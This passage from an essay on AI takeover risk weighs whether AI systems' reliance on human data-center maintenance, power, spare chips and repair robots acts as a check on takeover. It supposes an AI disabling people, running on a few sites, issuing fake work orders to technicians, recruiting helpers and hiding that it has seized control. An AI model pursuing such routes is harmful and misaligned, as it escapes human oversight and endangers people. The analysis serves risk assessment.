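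A site with diesel backup could fail even faster. After repeated voltage dips, a site like those in Virginia in 2024 could run on its generators until the fuel ran out, even with the grid working again, because nobody would be there to reconnect it.

Networks seem less of a problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba figures showing that 0.051 percent of switches connected directly to servers have a critical error or crash each month. Even if every such fault were permanent, fewer than 1 percent of these switches would fail in a year.

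Power faults are common even in a recent, staffed cluster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of one group of server failures to power faults, which the cluster's provider promptly fixed.

### Does dependence on people prevent an AI takeover?

Some people who write about AI risk think this dependence is a strong check. An AI system that killed or disabled most people would lose its electricity and then its spare parts. It would eventually need new chips too, and chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers for things like ultra-pure water and silicon. To keep running, the system would therefore need a large robot workforce first. People might notice that workforce being built, and governments could limit the number of robots or what they can do.

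Others think this check is weak, mainly because an AI system wouldn't need the whole economy. It might get by with one or two data centers and a power plant. Solar panels need no fuel, and they say nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run unattended for weeks or months. The system could also use the many chips in warehouses and other data centers as spares.

This argument is plausible for the chips but weaker for everything else the cluster needs. A solar site still needs working inverters, batteries and pumps, and someone has to carry a spare chip from the warehouse to the rack. The claim about unattended power plants also rests on reasoning rather than measurement, since nobody has deliberately left a plant that supplies a data center to run without people.

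A cluster that only runs a finished model can also tolerate some hardware failures. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that keeps a model running after one of its chips fails permanently. In a test on 80 chips, the system cut recovery time from 83 seconds to about 10. If the failed chip held the only copy of some of the model's weights, the system can continue without them. Losing 1/32 of the model's "experts", sections that each handle part of the work, barely reduced its accuracy. The system handles only single-chip failures, so it wouldn't help if a pump failure stopped the whole hall.

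Better software could also make up for lost chips. If improvements doubled what each chip could do in a year, a cluster that lost 22 percent of its servers would still do about 57 percent more work than at the start. An AI system that was good at research might use that time to design better robots.

Another objection is that people might keep doing the work. A technician who receives a work order can't easily tell whether a person or a program wrote it, and a contractor may not care as long as someone pays the bill. An AI system could also persuade some people that helping it is right, or hide that it has taken control. I find this the most convincing objection for the near future because it requires no new technology. Withdrawing staff can shut down a cluster only if the staff know there is a problem and agree to stop working.

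The check also does not deter an AI system that doesn't care about its own survival. A system with a badly specified goal might cause a disaster even if its servers were going to fail a month later.

The pump example suggests that the first few workers matter much more than any added later. With no repairs the hall lasts about two years, but with one prompt repair a year it could in theory last for centuries. Dependence on people would therefore be a strong check on a system with no workers, but a much weaker one on a system with a few dozen helpers or capable robots. A few dozen workers couldn't run a chip factory and its suppliers, though, and how much that matters depends on whether the existing chips last until robots can make new ones.

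### What maintenance robots can do

As of late 2026, robots can do some of the delicate work inside a rack, but no public report describes a large data center that runs without human maintenance.

In the most relevant demonstrations, Microsoft's research robots have removed and replaced every connector on a switch for its GB200 chips, with high success rates. The connectors fit tightly, so the robot has to guide them into the port by touch. Loose cables also get in the way, and grasping them one by one risks a tangle, so the researchers built a chopstick-like tool that slides between the cables and clears a space around the port.

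Microsoft's longer-term aim is a "self-maintaining system" (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), in which software directs robots to carry out repairs. The company wants robots to handle hardware from rack assembly to decommissioning. In 2024 its researchers said they were "at the very start of this journey" and preferred specialized robots to humanoid ones, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers*.

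Other companies are working on different parts of the job. Meta has tried motorized carts that move fully loaded racks, which are too heavy to move by hand (TechRadar, *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*). Hyperscale Data, a US company, plans to use humanoid robots at its data center in Michigan. In June 2026 it said that a subsidiary would start producing the first 30 in the third quarter (ServerNews, *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*, 2026). The announcement doesn't show that the robots can repair anything.

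None of these projects has publicly shown a robot replacing a large pump, rebuilding a generator or repairing high-voltage switchgear. An unattended site would probably need these repairs first, but companies have less reason to automate them because they are rarer and vary more than connector swaps.

Robots would also have to be very reliable. Turyshev suggests that at most about one operation in a thousand should need help from outside the normal robot system. At that rate, a gigawatt site with 400 operations per megawatt a year would still need outside help about 400 times a year, or more than once a day. A failed repair in orbit might mean waiting months for a supply launch, but on the ground a person can walk over and fix the problem. That gives companies a good reason to automate the routine work and keep a small staff for the rest.

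How many people a site needs also depends on its design. Turyshev's orbital data center uses standard cartridges that a robot can pull out and replace, whereas most racks on the ground are designed for people to handle. A company could build a ground site with similar cartridges and need far fewer technicians. The company could still require a person to restore power after an emergency shutdown, for example by keeping the keys to the padlocked breakers out of the robots' reach.
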